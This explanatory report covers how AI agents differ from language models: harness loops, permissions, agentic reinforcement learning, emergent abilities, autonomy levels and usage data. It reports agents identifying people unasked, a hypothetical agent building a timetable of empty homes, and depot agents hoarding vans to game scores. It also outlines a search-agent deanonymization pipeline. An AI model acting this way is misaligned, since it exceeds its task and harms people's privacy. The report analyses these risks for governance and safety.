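# How AI agents differ from language models in scope, autonomy and risk, and how unplanned functions emerge in use

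## What turns a language model into an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. By itself, it takes in text, or in many cases images, and gives back text. An AI agent is a system in which such a model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, observing the result of each. The first popular chatbots were LLMs with a text box attached. A coding assistant that reads a bug report, edits the program, runs the tests and edits again is an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes organisations that already use agents to process documents, answer customers' queries and write production code.

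The same model can be used on its own or as part of an agent. Most of the difference comes from the software around the model and what that software can access, though some now comes from training.

### How a model answers a prompt

Suppose a dispatcher at a delivery firm with nine vans pastes the day's addresses into a chatbot and asks for a route plan. The chatbot's software combines this request with standing instructions from the developer to form the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes what happens next. Software translates the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens one at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Software turns the new tokens back into text, and the dispatcher reads a route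 plan.

The model can use only what it learned in training and what the prompt contains. If nobody pasted in the morning's roadworks, the plan takes no account of them. The model does not retain the exchange, so when the dispatcher asks a follow-up question, the software sends the whole conversation again with the new question at the end, up to a maximum length called the context window. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) point out in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that recent model families still work this way in their basic chat form, proceeding turn by turn and keeping no robust record of a long task or of its permissions.

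The plan is only text on a screen. It may route a van over a closed bridge, but no van moves until the dispatcher acts on the plan, and the dispatcher is free to ignore it.

### The agent loop

Suppose the firm later connects the same model to four tools. One looks up live traffic, one reports each van's position and load, one moves a parcel from one van's list to another, and one messages a driver. The software that connects them, called the harness, runs the model in a loop. Reid and colleagues describe the steps as plan, act, observe and repeat, and do not count a system without that loop as an agent.

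At ten past one the dispatcher types a goal: get the rest of today's parcels delivered by six, without overtime. The harness builds a prompt from that goal, the firm's standing instructions and a list of the four tools, each with a description in plain language. The model's first output is a plan, which is to say some text about checking the traffic and then finding the vans that will run late. ("Plan" is a convenient word here and not a claim about minds. Reid and colleagues use it for outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them.)

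The model then outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters, in this case to request current traffic on the ring road. The harness, not the model, runs the lookup. It adds the answer to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The ring road is shut and van 4 is forty minutes behind, so the model produces a revised plan and a new call to move eleven parcels from van 4 to van 7. The dispatch system rejects the move because van 7 would be overweight. The harness adds the rejection to the prompt too, and on the next pass the model splits the eleven parcels between vans 7 and 2. Then it messages the three drivers.

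An agentic system has a set of capabilities and chooses among them as it works. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on agentic AI contrasts this with conventional software for an online shop, which creates an order, adds the items, takes payment and ships the goods, always in the sequence a programmer fixed. According to the guidance, programmers could build the same flexibility by hand, but the code would become harder to maintain and extend with each new feature.

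The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call, according to Bolin. That message may be an answer or a question. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent filing travel receipts finds that a hotel charge was rejected and pauses to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy. A cap on the number of passes can also stop the loop, though more crudely. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report that compares over a dozen agent systems, found such a cap in every harness reviewed, since a loop without one can drift or use up its budget before anybody notices.

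The outcome of an agent's work is the change it makes, not the message it ends with. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when what counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, if an agent reports "all parcels reassigned", the dispatcher has to check the dispatch system to confirm it. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls between one request and one reply. The dispatcher sees one message in and one message out, as with the chatbot, but much of the afternoon's schedule may have changed in between.

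### What each part of the harness adds

Writers use the word "harness" in different ways. Reid and colleagues reserve it for the software that runs the loop and call the tools and memory modules a "scaffold". In its post, Anthropic uses it for the model's instructions and guardrails and counts the tools separately. Liu uses it more broadly for everything that mediates between the model's output and an external action, keeps track of the task from one pass to the next and constrains what the model can do. Liu excludes the environment, which for the delivery firm means the dispatch database, the traffic feed and the drivers' phones.

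Some tools fetch information and others change things. With only the traffic and van lookups, the firm's system could advise, but the other two tools let it act as a dispatcher. Access to data also tends to reveal more than the task requires. A van's position is also its driver's position, so the feed used for routing could support inferences about the driver. And because the model selects tools by their descriptions, the wording of a description affects the system's behaviour. *AI Insights* gives the example of a pricing tool that a developer has described as a weather forecaster, which the model would then call when it needed a forecast.

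An agent's memory begins with its prompt, which grows as it works. When the prompt nears the context window's limit, many harnesses replace it with a summary (engineers call this compaction), so by five o'clock the model may be working from a summary of what happened at one. Longer-term memory usually sits outside the model, often in plain text files that the harness adds to the prompt at the start of a task. A note that van 7's tail lift is broken, or that a certain customer is never home before four, will affect next week's routes even though the model has not changed. Liu sees this as an advantage because the people who know the work can read and correct such a file without retraining anything.

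Permissions determine which tool calls the harness will execute. Anthropic's products let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent may read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. Some limits are only words in the prompt. Bolin describes how Codex tells the model which folders it may write to and when to ask the user. Codex also has a sandbox, a technical barrier around the commands the model runs, but it covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own rules. If the delivery firm instructs its agent not to message drivers while they are moving, the model will probably comply, but a messaging tool that blocks messages while the van's speed is above zero enforces the rule.

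A harness can also give an agent other agents to work with. The firm might run one agent for each depot and another to divide the vans among the depots. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both can edit. Once two agents are linked, neither agent's behaviour depends only on its own design. As of mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely built such networks deliberately. The exception was coding, where products start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

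### Training a model to act

A model trained only to chat makes a poor agent, even with a harness around it. Reid and colleagues argue that much of the recent improvement in agents comes from work inside the companies that train the models.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set out the change formally. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ so that its outputs earn more reward. In the older version, the model receives one prompt, gives one response $a$, and gets one score $r(a)$, after which the episode is over. Training maximises the expected score:

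$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[r(a)]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model considered as a policy, a rule for choosing outputs. In agentic reinforcement learning the model acts over $T$ steps. At each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, of which the model sees only a part; it takes an action $a_t$, which may be text or a tool call; and the world moves to a new state. Training maximises the total reward that the policy $\pi_\theta$ can expect over a whole run:

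$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}R_{T-1}\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, often zero until the task is complete, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. For the delivery firm, the older method would reward the model for a route plan that looks good to a rater, while the newer one would run it through many simulated afternoons and reward it for parcels that arrive by six. A traffic lookup at 1:10 would then earn credit because it made a good reassignment possible at 1:20.

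Many of these methods have the model attempt the same task several times and learn from the differences in reward. *SENTINEL* (2026) explains that the model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score, so tasks that are hopeless or trivial for it are wasted. The reward also has to be something a computer can check. Reid and colleagues attribute the strength of coding agents to this, since tests expose errors quickly. They judged agents weaker in areas like law, where a qualified person has to check the work. The same bias would presumably appear in a depot, where a simulator can count late parcels much more easily than it can score how unpleasant a driver's afternoon was.

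### Agency belongs to the system, and comes in degrees

If the dispatcher's chatbot and agent run on the same model, something besides the model must make one of them an agent. Liu concludes that capability belongs to the model and harness together, and decent evidence supports this. In an early demonstration that Liu cites, GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, solved 48.1% of a set of coding problems unaided and 95.1% in an iterative loop, beating the newer GPT-4 answering in one attempt. Those were short exercises, and the gains on messier work will probably be smaller. But a more recent benchmark, WildClawBench, keeps long tasks and their workspaces the same while changing the harness, and results still differ.

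Agency is also a matter of degree. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) proposes three conditions for "functional agency": the system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat minimally meets the first condition and fails the others, because its rule never changes. A self-driving car has a working model of what steering and braking do. A bare LLM adapts only to what is in its context. When it runs in the loop, that context also includes the consequences of its own actions, such as van 7's rejected load. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates agency from autonomy, which is how far the designers let the system run without its user. A firm could give its agent every tool and still require the user to approve each reassignment.

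Autonomy can mean freedom to choose the means to a goal that somebody else has set (solution autonomy) or freedom to choose the goal itself (goal autonomy). Of these, Miehling and colleagues require only solution autonomy for functional agency. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, say that in today's products only the human user has goal autonomy, while the agent has solution autonomy. For example, the dispatcher chose six o'clock as the goal, and the agent chose van 7 as the means. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, also leaves the choice of goal to humans at every level of autonomy. As the level rises, the agent takes over execution, then forming tasks, then breaking the goal into parts, and finally interpreting the goal.

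A vague instruction leaves an agent to decide some of the ends as well as the means. The delivery instruction "by six, without overtime" doesn't specify whether one late parcel is worse than half an hour's extra pay, or whether drivers keep their breaks. If the agent settles those questions, it settles part of the goal, though it has not picked a goal of its own in any strong sense.

### Competing definitions

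*Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legal and policy definitions, found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, and companies also define agents differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic's requires that the LLM direct its own process and tool use. An old-fashioned script that rebalanced a fleet of vans every night could arguably meet OpenAI's definition, but it would not meet Anthropic's.

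The terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" also cause confusion. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes them in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. In its account, an AI agent perceives and acts with some autonomy towards specific goals, while agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over longer periods. Reed and colleagues define agentic AI as an LLM that determines its own means, can call on tools and other AIs, and acts directly on outside systems. The delivery firm's single agent is therefore agentic AI by their definition, but by the OECD's it is only an AI agent until the firm adds the depot agents.

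The distinction matters because rules are written using these terms. *Mind The Gap* warns that a definition confined to the most elaborate systems would exempt a single model that plans and carries out a chain of actions with tools, even though such a model already poses the risks in question. The broader usage, in which agentic AI covers systems of one or more agents, avoids that exemption. Marketing, by contrast, can apply the terms too broadly. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has seen sellers use "AI agent" for chatbots with no connection to any external tool. A product's label is therefore weak evidence either way, and checking whether the system runs in a loop, and which tools are in that loop, is more informative.

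| | Language model answering prompts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt: addresses and a request | A goal, plus tool results that arrive along the way |
| Output | Text, such as a route plan | Text and tool calls, such as reassigned parcels and messages to drivers |
| Memory | The conversation, which software sends again each turn | The running record of the task, often with notes that last from one task to the next |
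| Reach | None beyond the reader | Whatever the tools and permissions allow |
| Human role | Reads each answer and decides whether to act on it | Sets the goal and the limits, and may approve some actions or check afterwards |

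## Latent capabilities and how agents put them to use

The delivery firm knew what each of its model's four tools did, but neither the firm nor the company that trained the model had a list of what the model itself could do. The training text was enormous and varied, and any regularity that helped the model predict it could end up in the model's parameters. Even text about parcels involves street layouts, arithmetic, several languages and the ways people describe their day. Developers discover the resulting abilities afterwards, by testing, rather than choosing them one by one.

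BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of language-model tests, has over 200 tasks, which is large for a benchmark but covers only a small sample of what people ask chatbots to do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks a model can perform from a few examples in its prompt. The abilities that tests miss include latent capabilities, which are things a model can do that its developers or users have not yet noticed, tested or put to use. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, list hidden functionality of this kind among the hazards that safety monitoring should look for.

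### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier results in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Another example is a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general kind of architecture and about three times as many parameters as the largest GPT-3.

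In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that the probability $p$ of getting a single token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters $N$:

$$p(N)=\exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where $c>0$ and $\alpha<0$ are constants. If an answer has $L$ tokens and scores a point only when all of them are right, then, treating the tokens as independent,

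$$\text{accuracy}\approx p(N)^L \qquad\text{while}\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens}\approx L\,(1-p(N)).$$

Suppose each token in a five-token answer has an independent probability $p$ of being correct. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the expected number of wrong tokens falls gradually from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, but accuracy, which requires all five tokens to be correct, rises sharply from 3% to 33% to 77%. The same model outputs can therefore show gradual or sudden improvement, depending on the metric.

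When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the sudden jumps between model sizes became gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their emergent tasks, the probability of the right answer was rising among small models whose accuracy was still near chance.

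Berti and colleagues object to this reply, arguing that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic poorly. An answer of 2724 instead of 9724 may need only one token corrected, yet it is off by 7,000. They also cite 2024 work by Du and colleagues in which jumps persisted under continuous metrics.

More recent experiments suggest that chance plays a large part in how capabilities emerge. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many models of the same size from different random starting points, or seeds. On some tasks the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see a sudden breakthrough with one seed and a smooth rise with another. According to Berti and colleagues, the probability of landing in the successful cluster changes gradually with size.

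In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia, a family of small open models, learned a simple repetition task. They used five model sizes with ten seeds each and tracked the probability that each model gave to the correct next token. Although this metric is continuous, it stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply within a short interval. The jump came at different times for different seeds and earlier on average in larger models, while some small models never made it. It coincided with a change in attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. When the researchers copied up to 16 of these patterns from just after the jump into a version of the model from just before it, the earlier version gained most of the ability. The models are very small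 by current standards and the tasks are simple, so the result shows that real jumps occur but not how common they are in large models.

Berti and colleagues, however, describe a study by Sun and Wang of several thousand public models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. Pooling so many differently trained models would probably obscure a jump in any one family. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still cannot generally tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

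Smooth improvement offers limited reassurance to someone deploying a model, because many practical tasks give no partial credit. If a model gets only four digits of a five-digit postcode right, the delivery goes to the wrong town. The ability becomes useful only when the model reliably gets all five digits right, however gradually it improved up to that point.

### Other things people call emergent

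The dispute concerns abilities that form during training. People also use "emergent" for abilities that were in a model all along but were discovered late. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes several definitions, one of which covers any property that a model shows without explicit training for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. GPT-3 came out in 2020, but researchers reported only in 2022 that it reasons better when a prompt simply tells it to work step by step. A discovery like that changes what people can do with a model as soon as they read about it, without any change to the model's parameters.

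A third usage covers behaviour that arises when a system interacts with its surroundings. Suppose each of the delivery firm's depots has its own agent, and late parcels lower that depot's score. Each agent might keep one van in reserve, leaving the firm short of vans. Testing the model alone would not reveal this behaviour, which depends on the scoring, the number of vans and the other agents. Berti and colleagues report studies in which groups of agents settled on shared conventions that nobody had given them.

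Mixing these up leads to bad inferences. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every benchmark they examined, we could not conclude anything from that about whether the depot agents hoard vans or what a better prompt will get the model to do next year.

### What elicitation adds

Elicitation means bringing out a latent capability through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. Improving the prompt takes the fewest resources. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues collected, it improved results on maths word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models did as well or better without it. The prompt could bring out an ability only where the model had already gained most of it in training.

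Tools supply fresh information and report errors, and they also let a model run a calculation instead of predicting the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites an observation by the evaluator Apollo Research that models that fail a test without tools often pass with a better set-up. It also cites a finding by METR, another evaluator, that on certain agentic tasks the set-up mattered much more than the model version.

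More computing time lets a model write longer reasoning, try more approaches and check more results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on performance. The main experiment gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points, though this figure rests on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The gains varied widely. On HealthBench, which tests clinical conversations, a budget hundreds of times the usual size added 0.3 points.

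Repeated submissions also helped more when the model got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. An agent in a loop gets a rougher version of this feedback from its tools, as when the dispatch system rejected the overweight van. The scores slightly overstate the models' performance, because one correct submission counted as success even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

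Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One harness was a simple loop, another had the model write a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the harness. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the elaborate harnesses on the harder questions.

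Passing a test is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failing one. A model that passes has the ability, at least under the test conditions, but a model that fails may lack it or may have needed a different prompt, another tool or ten times the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large token budgets, partly by solving harder tasks, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss more as models improve. A firm that tests its model only in a chat window learns rather little about what the same model will do when it runs in a loop with tools for several hours.

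### Inferring personal facts from ordinary text

Language models can infer facts about the writer of a text, which few of their builders had in mind. This capability follows fairly directly from the training objective, since people's age, home town and job all affect which words they use.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment complaining about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. To measure this ability, the researchers spent about 112 hours hand-labelling 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to 2016, for eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine off-the-shelf models and asked for the same attributes.

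The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4's first guess matched the label 84.6% of the time. Staab and colleagues estimated that this cost 1/100 as much as using human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. They found almost no signs that the models had memorised the profiles. Commercial anonymisation software deleted names and places but left slang and other indirect clues, so it did not prevent the inferences.

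The labels were inferences by careful readers, who could also see which forums the comments came from and search the web in hard cases. The 84.6% therefore measures agreement with those readers, not with verified facts. According to the survey, people could always make such inferences, and the models only speed them up. That is correct, but speed matters a good deal because few people would spend an hour studying a stranger's comments about traffic, while software can do it for everyone on the forum.

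### When the model can search

In that experiment, the model stopped after guessing "Melbourne". It could not check its guess, and a wrong guess would have looked just like a right one. An agent with web search can include the guess in a query, compare the people it finds with other details in the text, discard those who do not fit and search again. This way, it can find one person's name instead of an attribute that millions of people share.

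*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. The researchers knew who the users were because all of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An LLM summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. The researchers then gave each summary to an agent with web search. It named 226 of the 338 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

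They also ran the agent on transcripts of interviews in which a program had asked scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic had published the transcripts after redacting some details. By the researchers' judgement, the agent correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and got 2 wrong, though here nobody could confirm the matches for certain. In the other 22 cases, it refused or gave no name.

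A web-searching agent is hard to study because its results depend partly on a search engine. The researchers built a fixed pipeline so they could test each stage separately. It starts from a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. An LLM first summarises what each person has revealed. Software then converts the summaries into embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings) and picks the 100 accounts nearest to the profile. One LLM chooses the best candidate, and a stronger one checks that choice and gives it a confidence score. An attacker can raise the required score to increase precision (the share of answers that are right), but this lowers recall (the share of people found).

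| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, matching listed attributes such as city and employer | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then LLM reasoning with low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Embedding search, then LLM reasoning with high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Embedding search produces good shortlists but is a poor guide to whether its top result is right. Most of the reliability comes from the reasoning stage. Extra computing time helped only at the strictest setting, which allows the attacker almost no mistakes.

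All 987 people in that test had an account to find. In practice many would have none, and then every answer is a false accusation. If $\pi$ is the share of people who do have a match,

$$\text{precision}(\pi)=\frac{\pi\,T}{\pi\,T+\pi\,M+(1-\pi)\,F}$$

where $T$ is the rate of correct answers for people with a match, $M$ the rate of wrong answers for those same people, and $F$ the rate of answers for people with no match. With invented values of $T=0.5$, $M=0.03$ and $F=0.01$, precision is 94% when everybody has a match and about 33% when one person in a hundred does. An attacker can compensate by answering only when very confident. In a separate test on Reddit histories that the researchers had split in two, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method could still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision even if only one in 10,000 had a match.

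These success rates are probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile has not been careful about what they post, and their other posts may still identify them after the link is removed. The models may also have seen some of the forum posts in training. Success also depends heavily on the amount of text. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two sets of forums, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for those who discussed one film in both sets and 48.1% for those who discussed ten or more in both.

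In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to a real person during a harmless task without being asked to identify anyone, and did so more often when asked. They also revisited a well-known case in which researchers had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named people. With the least information available, agents recovered 79.2% of the identities, compared with 56.0% for the classical matching method.

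Model developers would find it difficult to block only this ability. Lermen and colleagues point out that their attack consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which people also want agents to do for legitimate purposes. The agents in their experiments stopped once they had found the person's name. With a messaging tool or write access to a customer database, agents following the same steps could contact the person or add the name to a file, though the experiments did not test that.

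### Four conditions for an unplanned function

An unplanned function is something a deployed system regularly does, or can easily be used for, outside its intended purpose. Such a function requires a latent capability, data for the capability to work on, a tool for obtaining or using the result, and a goal or cue that makes doing so worthwhile.

Suppose the delivery firm's agent has a year of notes like the one saying that a certain customer is never home before four, along with records of failed deliveries, and the manager asks it to reduce the failures. The model can infer a household's routine from scattered remarks. The records cover several hundred households, and the agent can save its inferences in memory files and use them to plan the next day's routes. Every delivery that succeeds at the first attempt counts towards the goal. Within a few months the firm could have a timetable of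 when hundreds of homes are empty, although the manager only wanted fewer wasted trips.

The timetable probably never appears if any one of these ingredients is missing. If the firm deletes delivery notes after a week, the agent has too little data. If the agent can neither save its inferences nor change a route, what it inferred is lost when the task ends. If nobody minds failed deliveries, it has no reason to look for patterns in them. Even with all four ingredients, the agent might not develop a timetable, because it could reduce failures in a simpler way, such as texting customers the night before.

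A slight goal or cue can be enough for an agent to use a latent capability. The agents that Ko and colleagues tested sometimes identified people when the task did not call for it. A person can also supply a cue at any time. For example, once the timetable exists, a dispatcher can find out whether a neighbour is away this week just by asking.

The firm directly controls three of the ingredients: what data the agent can read, which tools it has and what it is for. The capability comes with the model and can change when the supplier releases a new version or somebody raises the token budget. An agent that could not work out household routines in March may be able to by June, with the same records, tools and instructions.

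## Degrees of autonomy and how much is delegated in practice

An agent's tools and data limit what it can do. Within those limits, a firm also has to decide how often the agent stops to check with a person. The delivery firm could change that decision daily without changing the model, the four tools or the goal of finishing by six.

### Five levels, named after the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The table shows the delivery agent at each level, using the same example from the agent's first afternoon, when the dispatch system rejected eleven more parcels for van 7.

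| Level and user's role | Division of work | After the system rejects the load | How the dispatcher can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The dispatcher plans the afternoon and the agent helps on request | The dispatcher finds another split, perhaps after asking the agent for ideas | Controls every step |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both act, with some vans each | Either of them fixes it | Edits the plan or takes over any of the agent's tasks |
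| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice | The agent asks which customers could wait until tomorrow | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over directly |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval | The agent splits the load and asks only if the new plan needs overtime | Approves or refuses |
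| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision | The agent tries other plans until one works | Reads the log or switches the agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in the kind of question the dispatcher gets. A level 3 question, such as "Which customers could wait?", requires some thought about customers. At level 4, the dispatcher can approve a request such as "Move these three parcels to tomorrow?" with one click and without much thought. The paper lists this rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4, along with the difficulty of telling which actions are consequential enough to need approval. For example, swapping two stops may look trivial, but it matters if one of them is a pharmacy that closes at five.

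An agent's user can also be another agent. If the firm adds a head-office agent that assigns work to the depot agents, the head-office agent becomes their user. A depot agent could then ask its user's permission before every action without any person approving anything. A low level of autonomy at one link in a chain of agents is therefore weak evidence of how closely people are involved.

### Capability and permission

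The paper's main claim is that developers can set autonomy separately from capability, so even a weak agent can run alone if its job is simple enough. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a review procedure for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 (recognising patterns when called) to C5 (running a whole operation). That rating sets the highest level they may consider on a second scale, for permission, which runs from A1 (acting only when a person calls it) to A5 (acting alone under policies people wrote beforehand). They then work down from that level until the risk is acceptable. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

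Two of the company's systems run one level below their capability. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, traces the cause and starts jobs to fill them. It could do this from a single request (C4), but a person supervises it and approves consequential steps (A3), because a bad job can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers interpret some 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It can carry out analyses that engineers define (C3), but it only gives advice (A2). Staff can check the first system's output against reference data and reverse most of its mistakes. The second system's advice on what equipment a well needs is much harder to check, and a wrong choice is permanent once the equipment is underground.

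Zheng and colleagues give no error rates for either system, so although a company can keep the two ratings apart, we don't know how many accidents this prevents. The capability rating is also only as reliable as the testing behind it. Reviewers may rate a system C3 when it is really C4 if an ability appears only with a better harness or a larger token budget. A separate permission level gives some protection in that case, because discovering a new ability does not automatically give the agent new authority.

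### What a single scale hides

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of the program's course the model controls. On the first level, the software only prints the model's output. On the second, the model picks between branches that programmers wrote, and on the third it chooses a function and its inputs. On the fourth, it repeatedly decides what to run next and whether to continue. On the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. The delivery agent is on the fourth level because it runs in a loop with a fixed set of tools. It stays there whether the dispatcher acts as its operator or only observes, so two reasonable scales can describe the same system quite differently.

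Neither scale directly measures how long an agent works, how many kinds of action it can take or how much authority it has. Suppose one delivery agent runs unsupervised all night but can only reorder stops, while another works for twenty seconds at a time, with approval, but can cancel a customer's contract. The first is more autonomous, but the second could do more damage.

Lassiter and Bent rate agents separately on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and "temporal coherence", which means keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time. Five ratings are hard to fit in a contract or on a product label, so single scales will probably remain in use. But a single rating does not tell users enough about how to work with an agent. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they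 had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do.

### What Anthropic's users delegate

Much of the evidence on how people use this freedom comes from Anthropic, a company that sells agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where researchers could follow a session from start to finish. The second is the public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude models, and where the researchers could not tell which calls belonged to the same task. They sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from the API and had Claude judge the risk, autonomy, safeguards and human involvement in each.

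A turn in Claude Code runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as the user base doubled. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so users' habits and improvements to the product probably explain part of it. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

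Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

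The figures also fit other interpretations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who trust agents may also be more likely to keep using them for 750 sessions. And the interruption rate doesn't measure whether users stop the turns that most need stopping. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

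The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action.

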